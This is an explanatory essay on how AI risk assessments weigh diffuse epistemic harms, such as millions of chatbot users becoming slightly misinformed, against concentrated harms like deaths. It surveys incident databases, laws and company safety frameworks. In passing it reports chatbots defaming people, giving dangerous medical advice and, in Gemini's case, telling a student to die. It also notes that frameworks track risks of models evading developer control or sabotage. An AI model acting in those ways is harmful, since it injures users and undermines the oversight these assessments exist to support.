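# Comparing diffuse epistemic harms with harms to individuals in AI risk assessment

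## What are diffuse epistemic harms, and why must they be compared with harms to individuals?

AI risk assessment means working out what damage an AI system could do, how likely and severe each kind is, and which kinds to reduce first. Companies do it before releasing a chatbot, and regulators do it when deciding what to inspect. Some damage falls on particular people, as when a user dies after following bad medical advice or police arrest a man because a face-recognition system misidentified him. Other damage is small for each person but spread across many. Millions of people may come away from a chatbot with slightly less accurate beliefs than they would otherwise have held, possibly without any of them noticing.

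An epistemic harm is damage to people's ability to form accurate beliefs, or to the shared sources and institutions they rely on to do so. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) divides the threats from language models, the systems behind chatbots, into "local" ones, in which individuals let a model reason for them, and "global" ones, in which this habit becomes common enough to affect collective knowledge. Once enough people accept lower standards of justification, collective knowledge can become less well justified, and the lower shared standards can then lower individuals' own. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) lists more specific harms, including reasoning skills that weaken from disuse and personalised answers that keep users away from unfamiliar views.

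A diffuse harm affects very many people, but its effect on each is small or unnoticed. It often develops slowly, and nobody can trace any one person's loss to a cause. A concentrated harm seriously hurts a limited number of identifiable people.

### Four combinations

Some epistemic harms are diffuse and others are concentrated, and the same is true of physical harms.

When a chatbot defames someone, the harm is both epistemic and concentrated. The American activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of serious crimes against him. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let his suit go forward, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), though he has yet to prove the claims. A Munich court had gone further in May, issuing an interim injunction that held Google directly liable for an AI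 search summary that wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). Defamation is unusual among epistemic harms because the false belief held by readers harms someone else. *AI Gossip* (2025) makes a related distinction between epistemic harms directed at an individual user, who may act on a false belief by, for example, eating rocks, and the harms of machine gossip, which are social.

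Concentrated harm need not be epistemic. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, describe how the identity service ID.me failed to recognise Bill Baine's face when he claimed unemployment benefits in the United States. He went without that income for months.

Diffuse harms are not always epistemic. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) includes the strain that data centres put on local energy and water supplies, which may slightly raise each household's bills.

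The remaining combination, diffuse and epistemic, covers small errors and omissions spread across a whole population of users. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by type of harm. They found examples of every combination, with 22 cases of defamation, 5 of loss of life, 10 of pollution of the information ecosystem and 1 of excessive energy consumption. These counts are a poor guide to the relative size of the harms, because such a collection includes only events that somebody noticed and reported, and a single case of pollution may affect millions of readers.

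An epistemic harm can lead to a physical one. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If he is right, a false belief contributed to a bodily injury. The injury makes the case grave, so it should be classed as a concentrated harm with an epistemic cause.

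### Careless speech

One attempt to describe diffuse epistemic harm in detail is the idea of "careless speech". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, define it by form and content. The text must answer a factual question in a way that an average user would reasonably take as truthful. It must also have at least one of seven faults:

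- incorrect or invented facts
- reliance on a single viewpoint where several exist
- missing context
- no signal of uncertainty
- no references
- references with no real connection to the text
- inaccurate summaries of the sources it cites

An answer can therefore count as careless speech even if every sentence in it is true.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" is concerned with careless speech, and most of all with errors that only an expert would catch. When a chatbot recommends eating glass or invents a harassment charge against a professor, the injury is of the same kind as if a human had spoken, and the law already has categories for it. The paper argues that careless speech also does two other kinds of harm. The listener forms an inaccurate belief, which the paper calls "the harm of being misinformed". Over a longer period, such speech accumulates and erodes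 shared knowledge and the procedures by which people make and test claims to truth.

They also propose a mechanism for this accumulation. A language model tends to reproduce the statements most frequent in its training text, so majority accounts crowd out minority ones. People publish the output, and later models train on it. Their example is the Scots Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of it without AI, translating word by word from a dictionary and keeping English sentence structure. Few people read the pages closely enough to object. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT in January 2024 to answer in Scots, it produced English in a comic accent, which they take as a sign that the error had passed into the model.

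The evidence for this second, communal harm is limited. Researchers had seen deterioration after repeated training on machine output mainly in image systems, and Wachter and colleagues infer that the same is likely to happen with text. They concede that nobody could yet give a full account of the communal harms. Their examples come from the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, so they illustrate a type of error but don't show how often current systems make it.

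### Individual, collective and societal harm

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) offers a more general typology in *Beyond the individual*. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and classifies harms by whose interest is set back. Individual harm sets back an interest of an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across a group, whose members may be strangers. Societal harm sets back an interest that society holds beyond the sum of individual interests. One biased face-recognition system can cause all three. It discriminates against one person of colour, does the same to many others, and makes society treat its citizens unequally, which in Smuha's view is a loss even to people the system never scans.

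The step from collective to societal harm is the contentious one. Jun-E Tan, in an LSE blog post based on a 2023 talk, objects that Smuha does not clearly distinguish the two, and suggests drawing society as a network of people connected by their relations. On this view, individual and collective harms damage the people, while societal harms damage the relations, which can break even between two people who have suffered no direct harm. Tan's example is climate advertising in Europe that reached younger users far more than older ones, so that the generations saw different pictures of the same issue. The advertising data show the difference in reach, but Tan only presumes that it damaged social ties.

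Diffuse harm, as defined above, can fall into more than one category of this typology. If many millions of people each become slightly less accurate in their beliefs, that is a collective harm in Smuha's sense, however many people it affects, because it is a sum of harms to individuals. It is also a societal harm only if it damages something those people share.

Her word "wrongful" also needs care, because a risk assessor has reason to count damage whether or not anyone did wrong. The word suits a lawyer looking for a remedy, but *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes effects that build up from many lawful design decisions.

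### How the typical cases differ

Concentrated and diffuse harms tend to differ in six ways:

- The number of people affected runs from one to perhaps a few hundred in the concentrated case, and into the millions in the diffuse one.
- The loss per person runs the other way. It may be death or ruin for a few, against a change that most of the many never notice. Smuha calls one result the threshold problem: the loss to any individual is too small to justify the cost of challenging it.
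- Concentrated harm usually follows soon after the use of the system. Societal harm, Smuha observes, often appears only over the longer term, after many repetitions.
- An investigator can often trace a concentrated harm to a particular output. Diffuse harm has many contributors: components within a system, people within an organisation, and whole networks of organisations using similar systems.
- Death is irreversible, while a false belief is open to correction. But correcting a population means finding out who believes what, and Thomas and Bartolo point out that lost trust in public services is hard to restore.
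- Concentrated harm falls on persons. Diffuse harm may fall on persons, on something they share, or on both.

These tendencies have exceptions. Baine's trouble was concentrated, but it lasted for months and ended with his benefits approved. A false report just before an election could reach millions of people and do its damage overnight.

Smuha compares diffuse harm from AI with pollution, and Thomas and Bartolo follow her. One release of waste from a refinery may do little harm, but many releases add up, and a person with asthma can seldom prove which release caused the illness. The comparison is weakest on measurement, because instruments can track an oil spill or air quality, as Smuha acknowledges, but no comparable instrument exists for the health of public knowledge.

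### Why a comparison is unavoidable

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, and likelihood is how probable it is. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, summed over all possible outcomes. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people has an expected harm of 10 deaths. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines AI risk similarly, as the probability that a system will err, malfunction or be compromised by an attacker, multiplied by the expected impact.

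That formula fits events, but a diffuse harm often involves no event. The chatbot works as usual and each answer does almost no harm, but some overall damage is close to certain, so most of the disagreement is about severity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) rates severity on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale of imperceptible, endurable and crushing, which grades the effect on a person's life. Scope separately measures how many people are affected. Other writers use "severity" to mean the total badness of an outcome, which is the measure needed to rank outcomes. A harm that nobody notices is by definition at the bottom of Bostrom's scale, but its total badness could be large or small.

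*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a practical reason for grading severity, which is that it helps to prioritise limited resources. Suppose a developer has one spare week of testers' time before a release. The testers could work on conversations with users in medical danger and expect to prevent one death, or work on answers about public affairs and expect to remove a small error from the beliefs of several million people. Whichever job the manager picks, she puts one gain ahead of the other, even if she holds the respectable philosophical view that the two are incomparable. She faces the same problem when she decides whether to release the model with its existing faults or delay it.

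A choice of this kind determines which problem gets worked on next, but it is only a rough guide to how important a company considers each harm, because it also depends on what a fix would cost and how likely it is to work. A company that spends nine-tenths of its safety budget on physical injury doesn't necessarily consider physical injury nine times as important as the harms that get the rest.

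Risks can also end up ranked without anyone trying to rank them. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents and the filings of 328 companies, and compared the 1,901 incidents that had filings both before and after them. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, compared with 2% of "social system harms", meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

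Two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company Alphabet, show the pattern. In one, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved in the first incident but not the second. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that harms to the social system fall on everyone, so no single person can hold the company to account for them. The gap arose without any official deciding that the student mattered more than the Turkish public. Disclosing a risk is different from spending money to reduce it, and their study leaves open whether companies also work less on the harms they do not report.

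### Two invented cases

The two cases that follow are inventions, with round numbers for easy arithmetic. They concern the same chatbot in the same year.

Case A (invented): the chatbot's replies contribute to the deaths of 10 identifiable users.

In Case B, which is invented, the chatbot leaves each of its 200 million users with slightly less accurate beliefs about public matters than they would have without it, and nobody can identify an injury.

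Both harms have already happened, so likelihood is irrelevant and only severity is in dispute. In Case A, an investigator could name the ten people, read their conversations and argue about how much the chatbot was to blame. The case would still be one of concentrated harm even if some of the deaths might have begun with a false belief, as the Florida pastor's illness allegedly did. In Case B, an investigator could not single out any conversation, and could detect the loss only by comparing the users with the same 200 million people living through the same year without the chatbot. As described, Case B is a collective harm in Smuha's sense, but whether anything the users share was also harmed is not specified.

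Case B has 20 million users for every death in Case A. How much that ratio matters depends on how large a loss "slightly" means for each user, and on whether such small losses can be added together.

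## Which harms are excluded before any rating is made?

A risk assessor can rate only the harms on her list. Incident databases, reporting laws and company safety policies all set conditions for listing a harm. A harm that doesn't meet them receives no severity rating, so it leaves no record that somebody could dispute later, as even a low rating would. Some of the conditions exclude only Case B, and several of the strictest also exclude Case A.

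### Incident records

One influential set of conditions comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. An expert survey of AI risks later built its severity scale on CSET's work. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out the conditions after CSET staff had spent a year annotating about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems behaving badly. An AI harm must have four elements:

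- an entity, meaning a person, place or thing, that experienced
- a harm event (harm that happened) or a harm issue (harm that nearly happened or reasonably could), with
- a direct link to a consequence of the behaviour of
- an AI system.

The direct link is a but-for test, which requires that the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. The system need not be the only cause. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train ran on AI, but Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm.

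Epistemic harm can meet all four conditions. Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which usually nobody can observe directly. Their examples of intangible harm include "loss of trust or belief". Their suggested categories include detrimental content (such as misinformation) and harm to democratic norms.

When CSET adapted the framework to the AI Incident Database, it also set different standards for the harmed entity. Tangible harm must affect a "specific and potentially identifiable entity", such as the victim of a deepfake scam. For intangible harm, the entity need only be "characterizable", which means that a shared trait or experience distinguishes the group. One of CSET's examples is everyone whose pictures were used to train an image generator. The 200 million users in Case B easily meet this standard because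 they all used the same chatbot. The rule about victims is therefore more lenient towards Case B than towards Case A, although it might seem likely to exclude diffuse harms.

The direct link is harder to establish. Case B stipulates that the users would have had more accurate beliefs without the chatbot, so the but-for test is met for the population as a whole. But CSET's glossary also requires a clear chain of events from the AI to the harm, and nobody could reconstruct one for any particular user.

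In practice, Case B would be excluded earlier, because nobody would report a loss that no user has noticed. More than 99% of the database's reports were in English when Hoffmann and Frase wrote, and they also expect it to overrepresent newsworthy harms. Case A would probably leave ten bereaved families and lead to some lawsuits and a good deal of press coverage.

CSET reasonably treated the two types of harm differently because its annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred at all. In one case, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might see real distress. If a database mixes such cases with deaths, few researchers can reproduce its counts. Hoffmann and Frase left the severity of a harm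 and how far it spreads to a later version of the framework.

According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language-model pipeline to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and rate each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from CSET. The tracker's developers added the other three, including Epistemic Harm.

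The new category affects how epistemic harms are rated when they occur as single events, such as a fabricated news report that millions of people see on one day, but it does little for Case B. The developers warn that their scale rates individual incidents and therefore misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Adding up the ratings afterwards would not fix this, because Negligible also includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. If 10,000 reports each described one small chatbot error about public affairs, all of them could be rated Negligible for Epistemic Harm, alongside car crashes and stolen photographs that had no epistemic effect, and a researcher counting levels could not tell the two groups apart.

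### Incident definitions in law

Definitions written for governments are in some ways more open. The 2024 definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four types of harm: harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of certain legal protections; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

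Several of those words could cover a diffuse epistemic harm. A "series of events" can include a year of chatbot replies, so the harm need not happen all at once. "Indirectly" can cover false beliefs that cause harm through people's later actions. "Communities" is the most promising, because it allows for a victim other than a person. Whether Case B fits depends on whether the users lost anything they share, which its description leaves open. If they only suffered 200 million separate losses, calling that harm to a community would require some argument.

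The European Union's AI Act has a narrower term, the "serious incident", which triggers a duty to report to the authorities. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
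- serious harm to property or the environment

Case A meets the first condition, and the word "indirectly" helps include cases where a user acts on bad advice. The European Commission takes this approach in draft guidance it released for consultation in September 2025. One of the guidance's examples is a faulty analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

The Act leaves less room for epistemic harm than the OECD definition does, because it mentions neither communities nor a series of events. Epistemic harm would most likely qualify under the clause on fundamental rights, the only one of the four that does not use the word "serious" or set a similar threshold. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information, and a system that deceived voters about polling dates might well infringe an obligation that protects the right to vote.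 But the clause requires a breach of an obligation, and a slightly one-sided answer about pensions policy probably breaches none. Wachter and colleagues proposed a legal duty to tell the truth partly because existing law leaves so much careless speech unregulated.

### Persuasion at OpenAI

The developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks listing the dangers that could delay or stop a release. A category of harm must meet much stricter conditions to be included in these frameworks than in an incident database, because including it can commit the company to testing and safeguards.

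OpenAI included one epistemic risk, persuasion, in its original framework of December 2023, then removed it and later brought it back in a different document. In that framework, OpenAI undertook to measure and report the level of risk in four "Tracked Risk Categories": persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The levels ran from low to "critical", which for persuasion required content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. In 2024 OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model "medium" for persuasion.

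The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also absent from its "Research Categories", a list of capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the conditions for tracking.

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The criteria are based partly on an earlier framework from Meta.

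OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion did not meet. It wrote only that the framework covers risks meeting a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Persuasion is also narrower than diffuse epistemic harm, so Case B needs to be tested separately against each of the five criteria.

- Plausible. There must be an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm. Case B has a pathway to less accurate beliefs, but the criterion asks for one that leads to deaths or economic damage on the scale of OpenAI's definition. Somebody would have to argue that the beliefs produce disastrous votes or very bad investments, and nothing in the case as described supports that.

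- Measurable. OpenAI must be able to find or build tests of a capability that closely track the potential for severe harm. Persuasive power is testable, at least in part. Google DeepMind (2026) assigned participants at random to a comparison group without AI or to groups that a model steered, explicitly or non-explicitly, and measured their attitudes before and after. But the chatbot in Case B needs no talent for persuasion. Its users lose accuracy through ordinary errors and omissions, which a more capable model may well make less often. A threshold that comes into force as capability rises would be badly suited to a harm of that kind, however good the tests were.

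- Severe. Case B involves no known deaths, so only the economic half of the definition could apply. Taking "hundreds of billions" to mean at least $200 billion, the loss would have to average $1,000 for each of the 200 million users. That is a lot for a change in belief that nobody notices.

- Net new. The outcome must be one that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021, at the same scale, by the same actor or for the same cost. Newspapers, search engines and social media were already misinforming very large numbers of people in 2021. OpenAI's qualifications about scale and cost leave some room for argument, and cybersecurity needs that room as well, because cyberattacks are hardly new. On the whole Case B looks weak here.

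- Instantaneous or irremediable. The harm must be felt immediately, or else be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Case B fails the first half by definition, since nobody feels anything. The second half is a closer call, because nobody in Case B knows which beliefs need correcting or who holds them.

Case B clearly fails on severity, and its chances of meeting the other criteria range from arguable to poor. Even if a critic won every argument about measurement and remedies, Case B would still be excluded because it fails on severity.

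Case A also falls outside OpenAI's definition, because its ten deaths are far short of the thousands required. OpenAI would deal with them through its ordinary product safety work. A version of Case A a thousand times larger would involve 10,000 deaths and exceed the threshold, but Case B would not by itself cause a death even if it affected every person alive. Since the definition covers physical and financial harm but not the loss of accurate beliefs, Case B could qualify only through a financial estimate that nobody currently knows how to make.

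### The return of harmful manipulation

OpenAI brought persuasion back in 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

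OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a risk but does not rate it. For the other three risks, it estimates severity and probability and describes three tiers of increasing capability, with examples. It gives no estimates or tiers for manipulation, which it calls an exploratory subject, and it believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The decision to accept a risk involves reviewing the tiers for each category, so that step cannot be done for manipulation.

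The argument for monitoring has some force, because an influence operation depends on who is using a model and how they coordinate, which an investigator can see in account activity but not in a laboratory test. Immaturity is a less convincing reason, because OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it also describes most of them as exploratory and likely to change.

None of this would cover Case B. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives election interference and coordinated campaigns as examples. The chatbot in Case B has no strategy or campaign behind it. Monitoring would not detect Case B either, because the users are behaving normally.

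When OpenAI announced the new document, it said that the older one, the *Preparedness Framework*, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, but the reason was cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the framework to make release decisions, and announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the critical level for cyber capability.

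### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind is the only one of these three with a threshold for manipulation in its main framework. It added the threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, where this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

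This threshold is closer to epistemic harm than anything in OpenAI's tiers, since it mentions beliefs. Case B still falls outside it because the threshold is in the framework's section on misuse, meaning threat actors using a model to cause harm, and because it requires a substantial change, while the change in Case B is slight for every user.

Google DeepMind also argues that security measures that greatly hinder innovation would be hard to justify, because harm from manipulation develops at a "lower velocity" and society can defend itself. It still recommends the same protection against model theft for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks.

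The difference in the lower levels is more telling. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. It has defined them for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation, and says it may add others. A lower level for manipulation would suit slow and modest damage better than the existing threshold does, although the restriction to misuse would still exclude Case B.

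Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no category for manipulation. Its thresholds concern both known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to cover existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A collapse of public knowledge might fit that phrase, but no threshold in the policy would detect one developing. Anthropic says other risks are also important, and leaves them to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

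Anthropic's documents for lawmakers also leave manipulation out of their lists of risks. Its separate compliance framework for California's law covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company's June 2026 proposal for regulation named four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research.

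Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Like OpenAI, Meta requires a harm to be measurable before it can be included, but it also identifies some possible catastrophes that it will study further until it can measure them rigorously and designate them as catastrophic outcomes. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* discusses content safety and the model's general behaviour separately, as relevant to safety but outside the framework's catastrophic domains.

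All four companies work on accuracy or manipulation outside these documents, and they have a commercial reason to reduce their chatbots' factual errors even without a catastrophe framework. But no threshold outside the framework obliges a company to hold back a model.

### Frontier-AI law

Governments have begun to require such documents. Anthropic's examples are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The European and American rules differ sharply on epistemic harm.

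Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must follow a structured process to identify systemic risks, and they must include four specific risks whatever the process finds. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Signatories must also develop scenarios for each risk they identify.

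When OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament were objecting that a draft of the Code made testing for disinformation voluntary (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The final text, published three months later, included manipulation among the risks that signatories must consider. That probably explains why OpenAI brought the category back, since its new framework serves as its public summary for the Code. Anthropic has also signed, so it has to consider manipulation for the European market even if its own policy leaves it out. Meta declined to sign.

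The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human "behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI's definition refers to the distortion of behaviour, but its examples include campaigns to manipulate public opinion, so the two definitions may differ little in practice. The Code's explicit mention of beliefs is still useful for epistemic harm, because a campaign that changes what people believe about vaccines does epistemic damage before anyone skips an injection. Both definitions exclude Case B because they require the distortion to be strategic.

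Case B is more likely to qualify under the Code's requirement that signatories also look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to society as a whole. The Code lists features that make a risk more likely to count, such as high speed, difficulty of reversal and growth with the number of users. OpenAI requires a harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", but in the Code speed and irreversibility only add weight, so a slow harm that affects a very large number of people can still qualify. The main difficulty is that a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Ordinary errors are not obviously specific to those capabilities, since weaker models make them too.

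California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

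These numbers are far lower than OpenAI's. Spread over Case B's 200 million users, $1 billion is $5 each, and a year of slightly bad information could plausibly cost people that much. Case B would still be excluded, because even if the $5 were a loss of property, it would not arise from a single incident, and giving inaccurate answers is not one of the model behaviors the law lists. The law also leaves out risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form elsewhere, which would cover a large share of the errors a chatbot picks up from its sources.

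The single-incident condition excludes any harm spread across many small incidents, whether epistemic or physical. Case A has too few deaths for SB 53 in any event. But if a chatbot contributed to 1,000 deaths in a year through 1,000 unconnected conversations, those deaths would not count unless a court treated them all as one incident, whereas a single accident that killed 51 people could.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, applied to harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Like California's SB 53, it was limited to harms involving weapons of mass destruction or models doing things that would be crimes if a human did them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to SB 53, including California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only harm from a single incident.

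### Are high floors justified?

The best reason for a high threshold is focus. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work deals with many lesser harms. Anthropic similarly wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, rather than expand to address every obligation. This reasoning is sensible within limits, because a committee with a deadline for approving a release will probably think more carefully about three dangers than about thirty.

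Diffuse epistemic harms are also excluded because they are hard to measure. This is partly a concern about honesty, since a company can easily declare that it has not crossed a threshold nobody can test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) finds this weakness even in thresholds for more familiar dangers, where one company's largely qualitative indicators did not clearly correspond to specific tests. The problem would be worse with a vague threshold for harm to public knowledge.

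OpenAI also argues that persuasion should be handled outside the framework, through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse such as influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that many of the difficulties need society-wide solutions, and mentions its support for technical standards and state laws on tracing the origin of AI content.

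Fortune (2025) found specialists divided over the change, with several praising the clearer risk categories and others objecting to the removal of persuasion. The most detailed reply is Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this "gets OpenAI off the hook", since the company is still responsible for what its models can do. He considers the persuasion category one of the strengths of the 2023 framework, and says similar documents at other companies lacked it.

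He also objects that persuasion did not become a Research Category, and the critics seem to be right about this. OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. It included nuclear and radiological risks while acknowledging that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Persuasion is easier to study, and OpenAI had already tested for it. If the problem was that persuasion is hard to measure, it should have become a Research Category. The remaining explanation is that OpenAI did not think persuasion could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and it has not published an argument for that.

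The reply about other channels is harder to assess. Rules against political campaigning and investigations of influence operations may reduce manipulation more than a capability threshold did, and whether the missing threshold reduces testing and spending depends on budget decisions. But restoring the category would help less with diffuse epistemic harm than the dispute suggests, because the 2023 threshold described a model so persuasive that it could turn almost anyone against their own interests. A chatbot that leaves 200 million people slightly misinformed, without trying to persuade them of anything, would have counted as safe under that threshold.

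## How do severity scales equate different kinds of harm?

An assessor who compares deaths, financial losses and false beliefs needs a severity scale that covers all of them. Such scales usually have ordered levels, with an example or number (an anchor) for each kind of harm at each level. Two harms at the same level count as equally severe, so the scale implies an exchange rate between them, even if nobody meant to set one.

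One of the most detailed scales of this kind comes from a survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to assess 24 AI risks, using five levels from negligible to catastrophic. They adapted the levels from CSET's framework and from severity scales by Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT, with anchors for ten areas of harm. Four of the ten matter most here:

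| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most, such as limited misinformation | Moderately offensive content at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Highly offensive content, or harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
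| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence, affecting thousands |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover | Large coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation, such as nationwide disinformation |
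| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Societal breakdown, or a global breakdown of truth and trust |

"Casualties" can include injured people, but injuries without deaths are at level 2, so a rater would presumably take level 3 to mean 1 to 99 deaths.

Some of the scale's rankings are odd. At level 2, a widespread misinformation campaign ranks equally with a car crash that breaks several bones but kills nobody, or with a theft of $50,000. A single death is at level 3, above interference in an election. At level 5, the worldwide loss of truth and trust ranks equally with more than a million deaths.

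Saeri and colleagues do not defend these equations. They ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression but do not answer, although their scale implies between 1 and 99. They also warn that anchors at the same level might not be equivalent. Authoritarian lock-in, for instance, might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, in which case two anchors at the same level would differ by a factor of 100. They tested the scale on six experts before the survey and adjusted some thresholds, but they think proper agreement on anchors would need a separate study.

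### Money and lives

Deaths and financial losses are both given as numbers, so an exchange rate between them can be calculated, but each level covers a range and is consistent with many rates. At level 4, a loss of $100 million has the same rating as a million deaths, or $100 per death, and a loss of $10 billion has the same rating as 100 deaths, or $100 million per death. The boundaries between levels are more informative because they show how many deaths and how much money it takes to reach the same point on the scale.

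| Boundary | Deaths | Financial loss | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Top of level 3 | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of level 4 | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The scale equates one death with about $1 million at both ends of level 3. Within level 4, the number of deaths rises by a factor of 10,000 but the dollar amount rises only by a factor of 100, so the rate falls to about $10,000 per death at the top of the level. At the bottom of level 5 the rate is ten times higher, about $100,000 per death, although the number of deaths has hardly changed.

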